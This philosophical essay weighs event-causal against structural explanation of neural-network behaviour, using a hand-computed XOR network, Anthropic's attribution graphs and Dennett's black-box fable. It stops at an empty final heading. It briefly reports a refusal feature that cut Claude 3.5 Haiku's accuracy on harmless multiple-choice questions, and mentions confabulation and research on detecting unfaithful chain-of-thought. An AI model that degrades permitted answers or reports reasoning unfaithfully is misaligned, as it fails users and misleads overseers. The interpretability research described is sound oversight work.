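# Structural and event-causal explanation of behaviour in complex computational systems

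## Events, structure and the behaviour of a program

Event-causal and structural explanations are two ways to explain why a complex system, such as a computer program or a neural network, behaved as it did. An event-causal explanation gives the sequence of particular events that led to an outcome: the input arrived, one number rose, another stayed at zero, and the output followed. A structural explanation cites a lasting arrangement on which the outcome depends, such as wiring, a program's rules, the numbers inside a trained network, or the mathematical form of a calculation. Most people would say that a network's output is explained both by what happened during the run and by how engineers and training put the network together. They are probably right, but philosophers disagree about what the structure contributes that the events do not.

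### Explanations, events and structures

An explanation, as the term is used here, is an answer to a why-question, which is the definition Skow starts from in the encyclopedia article *Causal explanation*. The outcome is whatever the why-question is about. A statement can be true and detailed and still fail to answer the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately but explain nothing about how it develops or behaves. Similarly, anyone with access to a neural network can print out every number in it and still not understand why it behaves as it does.

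"Event" is harder to define. David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, counted flashes, battles and deaths as events, but also the presence of copper in a sample. By this definition, a number that sits unchanged in a computer's memory is an event too, and the contrast between citing events and citing structure starts to disappear. The contrast depends on a narrower definition, in which an event is something that happens at a particular step of a particular run, such as an input arriving or a unit taking a value. Part of the dispute is whether this narrower definition marks a real boundary or only a convenient one.

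*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) defines a structure as a complex thing whose parts constrain one another's behaviour. In Haslanger's example, she stuffs a dog treat into a hole in a ball and throws the ball, which rolls down a hill into a gully. We can explain why the treat is in the gully by saying that it was inside a ball and the ball rolled down the hill. Tracing the treat's own path through the air and down the slope would be a huge task, and a slightly different throw would make the account wrong. The explanation that mentions the ball is more stable, since the treat would have ended up in the same gully after a higher throw, in a stronger wind or inside a ball of another material, though probably not inside a cube. Saying that a loose treat belonged to a handful of treats would not help explain where it landed, because the treats in a handful do not constrain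 each other. Haslanger is mainly concerned with families, schools and economies, but the definition fits the units of a network at least as well.

### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a large collection of small calculations. Its basic part, the unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products along with one more number, the bias. It then passes the total through a simple non-linear function, and the result is the unit's activation. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the simplest and perhaps most common of these functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so that z becomes max(0, z).

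Units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its activations to the next, with no loops. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each has, which units feed which, and what function each unit applies. Engineers choose the architecture before training. Training then sets the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs on examples with the desired outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning* that the examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what any hidden layer should do. The role of each hidden unit therefore results from training and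 is not specified by anyone in advance.

A run of the trained network is a sequence of computed values. The first hidden layer computes its activations from the inputs, the next layer computes its activations from those, and so on up to the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this as "running the computation forward". The weights stay fixed throughout, while the activations change with each new input.

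Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parts of a neural network to those of an ordinary computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's compiled code, the architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the code, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. The parameters and architecture are structure, and a unit's taking a certain activation is an event. However, training is itself a long series of events, so the parameters have a causal history even though they don't change during a run.

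### A network small enough to work by hand

Goodfellow and colleagues introduce their subject with a network small enough to compute by hand. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and it has two hidden units and one output. Every weight from an input to a hidden unit is 1, so both hidden units receive the same sum, s = x1 + x2. The first hidden unit has a bias of 0 and computes h1 = max(0, s). The second has a bias of −1 and computes h2 = max(0, s − 1). The output unit multiplies h1 by 1 and h2 by −2, then adds the results without applying any further function, so y = h1 − 2 × h2.

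| x1 | x2 | s | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, a function called exclusive or (XOR). In the last row, the first hidden unit reaches 2, which on its own would make the output too high, but the second hidden unit is also active, and its weight of −2 brings the total back to 0.

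Goodfellow and colleagues chose these weights by hand. They write that training could reach the same solution, but in practice would usually not find such clean whole numbers. The example's structure therefore did not come from training, and the function of each unit is unusually easy to state.

### Two explanations of one output

Suppose the input is (1,0) and the output is 1. Why?

The event-causal explanation traces the steps of the run. The first input was 1 and the second was 0, so their sum was 1. The first hidden unit went to 1, while the second computed 1 − 1 and stayed at 0. The output unit then added 1 × 1 to −2 × 0 and got 1.

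The structural explanation describes how the network is arranged. One hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The other becomes active only when both are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. A network arranged this way outputs 1 whenever exactly one input is on, so it outputs 1 for (1,0).

Both accounts are true. The second is enough to work out the whole table, including the network's output on (1,1), which can't be worked out from the first alone. But a small change to the network makes it doubtful that the second is simply the better explanation.

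Changing the weight of −2 to 0 alters the network's structure but not its run on (1,0). The second hidden unit is still at 0, so it contributes nothing to the output whatever the weight is. Every activation is the same as before, and the output is still 1. On (1,1), however, the same change makes the output 2, which is wrong.

This weight, w, affects the network's output in only one row of the table, the one for input (1,1). On the other three inputs h2 is 0, so w drops out. On (1,1) the output is 2 + w, which equals 0 only if w is −2.

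Philosophers say that an outcome counterfactually depends on a factor when the outcome would have been different had the factor been different. The XOR pattern depends on the −2 in this way, but the output of 1 on (1,0) does not. A part of a system's structure can thus matter to a pattern in the system's behaviour without mattering to a given instance of that pattern. An explanation of this particular output that cites the −2 cites something that made no difference to it.

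In a single case, the output still depends on some parts of the network's structure, though not on others, and one has to check which. If the weight from the first hidden unit to the output is set to 0 instead of 1, the output on (1,0) falls to 0. If instead the weights stay the same and the second hidden unit's bias changes from −1 to 0, that unit's value on the same input rises to 1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

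Even for the pattern, the explanation depends on exactly how the question is worded. With w at 0, the network merely counts its inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2. It no longer computes XOR, but its output is still 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Only setting w to −1 breaks this weaker pattern, because the output for (1,1) is then also 1. Asking why the network gives 1 only for unequal inputs is therefore different from asking why it computes XOR. Almost any value of w would produce the first result, but given the rest of the network, only −2 produces the second.

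### Explaining an instance and explaining a pattern

Theories of explanation have long allowed for both kinds of target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientific explanation can account for particular events, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, or regularities, such as the tendency of monopolies to raise prices. In the small network, the instance is one output on one occasion, while the pattern is a fact about all four possible inputs and holds even if nobody ever runs the network on (1,1).

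For this network, a set of event-causal explanations could perhaps replace a structural one, because there are only four runs and their four short histories together imply the whole table. The histories would still make it look like a coincidence that the four results match XOR, although a defender of event-causal explanation could reply that each history mentions the same multiplications and that a reader can see the common arrangement for herself. The proposal fails for a larger network because, as Olah observes, the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could work through it case by case. A programmer who reverse engineers an unfamiliar program avoids this problem because the code is a compact description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of the network, but they help only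 if someone can understand them.

That condition is demanding. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that one could in principle write out a large language model in full as one giant mathematical function, but that this would be useless on its own as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context. They want a mechanism, meaning an account of the component parts and how they interact to produce the behaviour. Finding the right parts is also difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the obvious structural components of a network, its neurons, parameters and attention heads (units of a language model that move information between words), often do not correspond to any meaningful role. In the small network they correspond perfectly, because its makers chose the numbers with the roles in mind.

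### Whether structural explanation is distinct, and whether it is sound

Two questions about structural explanation are easily confused. One is whether it differs in kind from event-causal explanation or is the same thing at a lower resolution. The other is whether it is sound, meaning that the structure it cites accounts for the outcome. Someone could hold that citing a network's weights is ordinary causal explanation and also that most such explanations are wrong. The claim about the idle −2 is unsound, whichever kind of explanation we take it to be.

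A single output is a harder test than a pattern of whether structural explanation is distinct from event-causal explanation. Skow holds that only an explanation of an event can be a causal explanation, and a pattern across four possible runs is not an event. If this classification is right, structural explanations of patterns are non-causal more or less by definition, which settles little. It matters more whether structure also explains the single output on (1,0), and if so, how.

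Lewis holds that explaining an event always means giving information about its causal history, and that this information may be very abstract, so he counts structure as information about causes. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, treats structure as one more cause, on the model of a switch that someone has wired to either a light or a bell. The switch controls when something happens, the wire controls which thing happens, and changing either one can change the result. Other philosophers hold that structure can explain without causing anything. In an example Skow takes from Marc Lange, Smith fails to share twenty-three strawberries evenly among three children because twenty-three is not divisible by three, a fact that seems to give no information about what caused the failure.

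Philosophers of computing are divided in the same way. Geiger and colleagues follow a tradition that treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and they acknowledge that others, including Gualtiero Piccinini, explicitly deny that it is causal.

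## Explaining an output by the events that led to it

### Causal histories

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which is the most permissive form of event-causal explanation. His example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these causes has causes of its own, going back as far as the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could give the whole history, and Lewis doesn't think anyone has to. An explanation is better the more true information it gives of the kind the questioner wants, and no fixed amount makes it complete.

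For Lewis, an event belongs to an outcome's history if the outcome counterfactually depends on it, either directly or through a chain of such dependences. This gives sensible results for the small XOR network. The output of 1 on (1,0) depends on the second hidden unit staying at 0 and on the first reaching 1, which in turn depends on the first input being 1. The output weight of −2 is idle here, so it isn't part of this output's history, but it is part of the history of the output on (1,1).

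Structural facts can be part of such an explanation in two ways. A weight on which the output depends can count as one of the causes, because Lewis defines events broadly enough to include a thing's staying as it is. More general structural facts describe the causal history without identifying anything in it. For example, an engineer might explain a machine's behaviour as underdamped negative feedback without knowing which part acts as the damper. Lewis counts this as information about the history, along with information about what the history does not include. If a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, calling his presence a coincidence explains it by ruling out a plot.

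Lewis tests the thesis on difficult cases. In one, a beam of light crosses a block of uneven glass and passes through point C because C lies on the quickest path between the points where the beam enters and leaves. This explanation depends partly on glass the light has not yet reached, which cannot have steered it to C. Lewis replies that anyone who understands the explanation already knows that the beam bends according to the glass around it, and so learns something about the glass it did pass through. In another case, a star stops collapsing because the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics, leaves no denser state for it to enter. Lewis says we learn from this that nothing caused the stopping apart from whatever caused the collapse, which is still information about causes.

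Lewis's reply about the star makes his thesis very hard to refute, because if "nothing further caused it" is causal information, then almost any non-causal explanation of an event will supply some. He shows that structural explanations can contain information about causes, but not that this information is what makes them explanatory. In the star's case, the exclusion principle, which is not an event, seems to provide most of the explanation.

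### Tracing connected processes

Wesley Salmon gave a more physical account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A baseball's flight is a causal process because a scuff on the ball travels with it. A moving shadow is not, because a change to its shape at one point disappears as the shadow moves on, unless someone keeps intervening. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and dent each other. Salmon explains an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it and those that make it up. His account relies on production, the relation between an effect and the events that brought it about through a connected process, rather than on dependence, as Lewis's does.

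However, a connected process can include much that is irrelevant. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard cue passes both momentum and a smudge of chalk to the ball. The moving ball transmits both marks, but only the momentum explains where it goes. The idle −2 is irrelevant in the same way as the chalk. An ordinary processor running the network on (1,0) would fetch that weight from memory, multiply it by 0 and add the result to the total, so a physical process connects the stored weight to the output. Salmon conceded in 1997 that connecting processes don't explain an outcome on their own, and proposed adding facts about which factors are statistically relevant to it. According to the encyclopedia, this may not be enough, because rival causal claims can imply the same statistics.

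Paul Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, adds that a list of causes should separate those that contributed to the outcome from those that worked against it. For example, a patient died because of bubonic plague, despite a course of tetracycline. Likewise, the network's output on (1,1) was 0 because the second hidden unit became active, even though the first unit reached 2. Such a list can be true even if it omits many causes. Humphreys is concerned only with single events, but he argues that the world must also contain lasting structures. Otherwise we could not explain why a regularity that appears under experimental controls breaks down when the controls are lifted, even though the same causes still operate.

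### Attribution graphs

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a way to trace the events inside a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its individual neurons are poorly suited to causal explanation because each tends to respond to many unrelated things.

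The researchers therefore begin by training a replacement model, which swaps the neurons for a much larger set of units called features. The features are trained to reproduce the neurons' combined output while nearly all of them stay at zero on any given token. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, many of which represent something recognisable, such as Texas. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

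Next, Ameisen and colleagues fit the replacement to a single prompt. They add error terms that make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they freeze the model's attention patterns, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but they warn that it may do so by a different mechanism.

They can then draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

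A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s on this prompt and w is the weight from s to t in the fitted replacement. In the small network on (1,0), the edge from the first hidden unit to the output would be 1 × 1 = 1, and the edge from the second would be 0 × (−2) = 0. On (1,1) the same two edges would be 2 and −2. The weights are the same in both runs, but the edges differ, because an edge measures what a connection contributed on one occasion.

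Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so in the last step an algorithm prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the researchers group related features by hand.

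In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then checked the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an event-causal explanation of the kind Lewis describes, supported by tests showing that the later steps depend on the earlier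 ones.

### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures come from the frozen attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model drew on that word. Other failures come from the error terms. When Haiku refused a malware request that was written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

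A subtler problem is that the graphs show only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. Explaining why the model confidently makes something up therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graphs omit inactive features by default. A graph of the small network on (1,0) would likewise leave out the second hidden unit because its edge is 0, even though the unit's staying at 0 is part of the output's causal history by Lewis's test.

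Later work has fixed part of this problem. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of interacting features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, then applied that approach to multiple-choice questions, which the original graphs had failed to explain. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant harm. The team found that a single refusal feature helped turn attention away from the right answer, and counteracting it raised accuracy to 93%. A team at Fudan University has built replacement models that cover attention as well as neurons, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate such graphs for a small open model.

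Tracing has also become faster. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computed graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters in a minute or two at most, though still with attention frozen. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of graphs, which in 2025 took hours of human labelling. Other tools show the intermediate steps without the connections between them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present one such tool, an improved "lens" that reads off the concepts present at each layer of a model. Anthropic's team has meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to immediate safety work, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

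Each attribution graph still explains the output for a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the method to check models' written reasoning, defines the graph as "prompt-specific". The Oakland graph has the same shape as the Dallas graph, which suggests a general way of answering such questions, but the researchers had to draw and compare both graphs to find that out. Comparing prompts doesn't always reveal a shared feature, however. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

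### Dennett's two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) tells a story about what might still be missing even if tracing worked perfectly every time.

A copper wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. The red light flashes whenever someone presses *a*, and the green light flashes whenever someone presses *b*. The amber light never seems to flash. Scientists run billions of trials and suppose that the buttons send two different signals, perhaps a low voltage and a high one. But when they tap the wire, they find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits.

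The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through billions of operations to the light it turns on, and they understand every step. A given string always turns on the same light. If they change even one bit of a string from box A, the amber light nearly always comes on, as it does for almost all random strings. But they can't predict a new string's colour without running it through the box or simulating the box by hand. Some begin to call red and green "emergent" properties.

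Box A contains another computer, of a different make and with a different program. It consults a fast internal clock before composing each string, which is why the strings never repeat. The scientists also discover that about once in a billion presses the "wrong" light comes on.

Eventually the builders, Al and Bo, explain the boxes. Each had spent years building a database of true statements about the world and software for deducing more. When someone presses *a*, box A picks a statement that is true according to its database, writes it in English, encodes it as bits and sends it. Box B translates the sentence into its own language, checks it against its own database, and flashes red if it is true, green if it is false, and amber if the string is not a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can make a red string by encoding a true sentence such as "Houses are bigger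 than peanuts". The rare wrong light presumably occurs when the two databases disagree.

### What the fable proves

The fable does show that the scientists could have a complete event-causal explanation of every flash and still have no explanation of the pattern. This is not specific to computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a gas expanding into a larger container. A record of every molecule's path would leave out the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure.

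The missing explanation may still be causal. In the tale, some philosophers deny that the link between button and light is a causal regularity, and others answer that pressing *a* causes the red flash as surely as turning a key starts a car. They argue that everyone would have called the link causal if the wire had carried a high or a low voltage, and that a more roundabout mechanism doesn't make it less so. Dennett seems to agree with them, since he presents the tale as his reply to critics who took him to hold that content, what a sentence or belief is about, has no effects.

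Lewis can also say what the scientists lacked. On his account, explaining a kind of event means saying what the causal histories of such events have in common. Struck matches light because in each case friction creates small hot spots, which release oxygen from a compound and set fire to the match head. Similarly, after almost every press of *a*, box A selects a statement that it stores or deduces as true, and box B checks it against its own database and gets the same result. The databases agree because Al and Bo filled them with facts about the same world, which is also part of the causal history, though it happened long before anyone pressed a button.

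This answers the charge that the builders' explanation is non-causal, but it still gives structure a role. In the small network, the histories for (0,1) and (1,0) are identical from the hidden layer onwards, so it is easy to say what they share. It is harder for (0,0) and (1,1), which both give 0. On (0,0) neither hidden unit is active, while on (1,1) both are and their contributions cancel. In both runs h1 equals 2 × h2, but this relation is not a step in either history. Lewis can describe what the histories share, but to explain why this relation matters he needs a fact about the network's structure, that the output weights are 1 and −2. The output on (0,0) does not depend on that fact, because it would have been 0 whatever the weights were. The twelve "during" prompts present the same difficulty on a larger scale.

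All this concerns the pattern and leaves open whether a sentence's truth can also help explain a single red flash. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue, against Lewis, that a property can explain an event without being among its causes.

The philosophers in the tale also object that red can't correspond exactly to truth in English, because some truths are too long for 10,000 bits and some of what Al and Bo entered has since proved false. A better definition might be a fairly short English expression of something box B "believes", though critics find fault with that too. Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better candidate. That seems fair, since a slightly inexact explanation of a pattern can still be far better than none.

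A more serious objection is that red and green are just very complicated syntactic properties, which depend on how the bits are arranged and not on what they mean. Al and Bo ask whether the objectors would say the same if they had found the two of them inside the boxes, playing the same trick by hand. Some philosophers answer that in a sense the men were inside, since they had modelled the databases on their own beliefs, while others conclude that nothing has meaning.

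Dennett grants that some syntactic description of the red strings must exist, since box B is a machine that responds to bits. He denies that anyone could state it compactly or use it to produce new examples, whereas a child can produce them by saying something true. A defender of the syntactic view could reply that this is only a fact about human convenience, but even a complete description of which strings turn on box B's red light would not explain why box A, a different computer running a different program, keeps sending strings that fit it.

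## How the question asked selects a trigger or a structure

The scientists in Dennett's tale could explain why the red light flashed when it did, but not why pressing *a* kept turning on the red light rather than the green one. Someone who asks "Why did the red light flash?" could want either explanation. Several philosophers have concluded that a why-question is incomplete without a contrast, the alternative that the answer has to rule out. On their view, the contrast determines whether an event or a structure answers the question.

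### One A among fifty students

Alan Garfinkel developed this idea in a 1981 book on explanation in social theory, and Haslanger retells one of his examples. An instructor announces that she will grade a class of fifty on a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary, who wrote an original and thoughtful final exam, gets the A.

Garfinkel argues that "she wrote a good final" doesn't explain why Mary got an A in a class graded on a curve that allowed only one. She could have written the same exam and received a B if Bob had written a better one. The adequate answer is that she wrote the best final in the class. Her good work was still a cause of the A by Lewis's test, since she wouldn't have received it if she had written a poor exam. An event can therefore be a cause of an outcome without ruling out the alternative that the questioner has in mind.

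The rule also changes what the alternatives are. If each student could get any of the three grades regardless of the others, there would be 3^50 possible results, or about 7.2 × 10^23. Under the curve there are 50 ways to choose who gets the A, and then the instructor must choose which 24 of the other 49 students get Bs. The number of possible results is

50! / (1! × 24! × 25!) ≈ 3.2 × 10^15,

which is about one in 227 million of the original possibilities. Garfinkel calls the set of alternatives the contrast space, and calls a rule that shrinks it in this way a structural condition. In the larger space, Mary's grade and Bob's are separate facts, and we might explain the single A by supposing that everyone else had partied the night before. In the smaller space the grades are linked, because every result that gives Mary the A denies it to Bob.

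The curve by itself explains why there was exactly one A. It can't explain why Mary got it and Bob didn't, since it applied equally to both, but it does make the comparison between their exams decisive. Explaining why Mary got an A and Barack Obama did not requires neither the curve nor the exams, since only Mary was taking the class.

In the small XOR network, the values of the two hidden units need a joint explanation, as Mary's and Bob's grades do. The first unit can be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be 0 or 1. If they varied independently, there would be six combinations, but only three ever occur because both units receive the same sum. The first unit is never 2 while the second is 0, a combination that would make the output 2.

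### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske drew a related distinction in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He treated a piece of behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. In a passage that Haslanger quotes, he distinguished two causes we might want to know about: the triggering cause, which caused C and so made the process happen now, and the structuring cause, which caused C to cause M rather than something else.

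In Dretske's example, Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance explains why he stood at that moment and not a minute earlier, but not why he stood instead of clapping or taking off his hat. Haslanger suggests that to explain the second, we need to know that Clyde is the Queen's subject and that etiquette requires her subjects to stand.

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a friend's garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the door's motor. We could follow every step and still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or somebody wired it that way as a joke. In Ross's example of the switch wired to either a light or a bell,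 flipping the switch is the trigger and the wiring is the structure.

Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) applied the distinction to a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming structure it. With different software, the same hand movement might turn a camera in a game.

The computer example makes the term "structuring cause" ambiguous, because Dretske defines structuring causes as events, but hardware and programming are standing conditions. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, applies the definition literally and takes the structuring cause of a thermostat's turning on the heater, rather than the washing machine, to be what someone did when installing it. An explanation that cites the installer's work is event-causal and goes further back in time, while one that cites the wire the installer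 left behind is structural. In a trained network, the weights correspond to the wire and training corresponds to the installer's work, though in the small network the installers were the people who chose the numbers.

We can often give the structural explanation without knowing the history. Ludwig imagines someone who has existed for five minutes. We would still explain this person's behaviour by his reasons, although he has no past learning to cite. Likewise, a network that acquired its weights by accident would give the same outputs as one that learned them, and the weights would explain those outputs equally well. Soon's *Social structural explanation* separates the causes that originated a social pattern from those that maintain it. Slavery, for example, is among the originating causes of racial inequality in the United States, but social theorists also want to know why the inequality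 persists after some of its original causes have weakened.

### From the individual to its position

Haslanger combines Garfinkel's and Dretske's ideas in an account of structural explanation. She distinguishes a position in a structure, which she calls a node, from whatever occupies it. In chess, any object that serves as a bishop moves diagonally. Haslanger argues that when a thing's behaviour depends on the position it occupies, we should explain what happens at that position and then add that the thing occupied it.

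This is why the best explanation of where the dog treat landed was about the ball, and why it doesn't matter whether the treat was bacon or beef. Similarly, Mary's parents and her breakfast are irrelevant to her A, given the curve and the other exams. In a neural network, a hidden unit's function, bias and connection weights matter, but the chip that computes it usually doesn't.

The main benefit of this shift is stability. An explanation by position also applies to other occupants of that position, just as the explanation that mentions the ball still holds if the throw is different. Haslanger gives the social example of Lisa and Larry, a couple with equal talents and no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby in a place where they can't afford decent childcare and where women earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa quits her job. Her decision triggered this, and she made it because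 she wanted what was best for her family. But Larry may have wanted the same thing, so her wish doesn't explain why she quit and he didn't. The wage gap and the lack of affordable childcare help explain it, and they would also help explain a similar choice by Mona, a woman with a different upbringing and personality.

A stable explanation, one that holds however the ball bounced, doesn't identify which bush the treat ended up under. In social cases it can also be hard to separate the structure from the individuals. Clyde stands because of etiquette only if he knows the rule and sees the Queen come in, so the explanation may be partly psychological, as Haslanger acknowledges. Soon argues more generally that norms and ideologies exist partly in people's heads, which makes it difficult to treat them as a separate and more basic cause.

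*Dretske and the causality of reasons* adds that behaviour can sustain a social structure. Suppose rebels have just deposed the queen, and she walks into a room where a duke is sitting. If he stands, he recognises her as queen, and if nobody recognised her, she would no longer be queen. By contrast, a thermostat doesn't make the room cold by turning on the heater, and running a trained network doesn't change its weights. The network's structure is therefore easier to separate from its behaviour than a monarchy's is.

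### Three questions about one run

Suppose the small network has just run on (1,0) and given 1. It now runs on (1,1) and gives 0.

When someone asks why the system gave 0 this time rather than 1, as it did the time before, they want the trigger, which was the second input coming on. The weights were the same in both runs, so they can't account for the difference.

Suppose we ask why a network gave 0 on a particular input rather than 2. A network that only counted its inputs would have given 2 on the same input. The relevant difference is a weight that is −2 in the first network and 0 in the counting network, so the answer should cite the network's structure.

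Either an event or a structure may explain why turning on the second input lowered the output rather than raising it, depending on the comparison we are making. This is so even though the question looks like Dretske's question about structuring causes, where we take a cause for granted and ask why it had one effect and not another. When the first input is off, turning on the second raises the output from 0 to 1. When the first input is on, as it was here, turning on the second lowers the output from 1 to 0. If we are comparing these two cases, the answer is that the first input was already on. If we are comparing the network with the counting network, whose output would have risen from 1 to 2, the answer is the weight of −2. The wording of the question doesn't specify which comparison to make.

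Ludwig raises a similar difficulty for Dretske's theory of belief. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. The belief therefore causes no single movement M, and there is no single link between C and M for past learning to explain. Dretske's thermostat does not have this problem because its trigger has only one effect. Even in a very small network, an input is more like a belief, because its effect depends on the other inputs.

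Haslanger adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that an explanation must find a relevant difference between what happened and the alternative, which resolves all three questions. If the alternative is another run of the same network, its inputs and activations may differ but its weights and architecture do not. If the alternative is a different network running on the same input, any difference in output must come from a difference in parameters or architecture. To select a structural explanation, the questioner must therefore ask "why this rather than that?" and also specify what stays the same in the alternative.

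### When two explanations share a question

Haslanger concludes that triggering and structuring causes need not compete, because they explain different things in different ways. Pacherie, in *Metaphysical worries*, finds the same idea attractive as a reply to an old problem about the mind. If events in the nervous system fully explain why my arm moved, my reasons seem to have nothing left to explain. Dretske replies that the neural events explain why the movement occurred when it did, while my reasons explain why I made that kind of movement in those circumstances. Maestrello (2013), in *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation*, calls this the "two explananda strategy", because each explanation has its own explanandum, or thing to be explained. Pacherie admits that the account remains largely undeveloped.

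The strategy works for the first two questions about the network, but not in general. Suppose someone asks why the network gave 0 on (1,1) rather than 1, without saying what the alternative shares with the actual run. The output would have been 1 if the second input had been off or if the weight had been −1 instead of −2, so the event and the structure both answer the question.

Ludwig's analysis shows why we should expect such overlaps. On his reading, a structuring cause contributes to the same effect as the triggering cause, by bringing about a condition necessary for the effect. The drop in temperature and the installer who wired the thermostat both helped turn on the heater. The distinction is also relative to the effect, because the installer's work triggered an earlier event, the connecting of the thermostat to the heater.

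Two explanations that share a question can both be true, as they are here. They become rivals when one leaves nothing for the other to explain, or when someone offers one as the better answer. Haslanger, for example, asks why women continue to be economically disadvantaged relative to men rather than reaching parity. Women might have less innate ability for well-paid work, they might prefer to spend time with their children, or they might occupy positions in an economic structure that keeps putting them at a disadvantage. All three proposals address the same contrast, and Haslanger defends the third. If innate differences explained the whole gap, the structure would explain none of it.

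Even in Lisa's case, Haslanger treats the triggering explanation as a poor answer to her question rather than a good answer to a different one. She is therefore right that the two kinds of explanation *need* not compete, but it would be wrong to say that they never do.

Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports that Dretske is also commonly criticised for explaining why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when his critics wanted to know how the state's content mattered each time. This complaint is fair if a structuring cause explains only the general pattern, but structure can also matter to a single output. When the input is (1,1), the output of 0 depends on the −2 in that run.

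### Whether the choice of question makes the answer subjective

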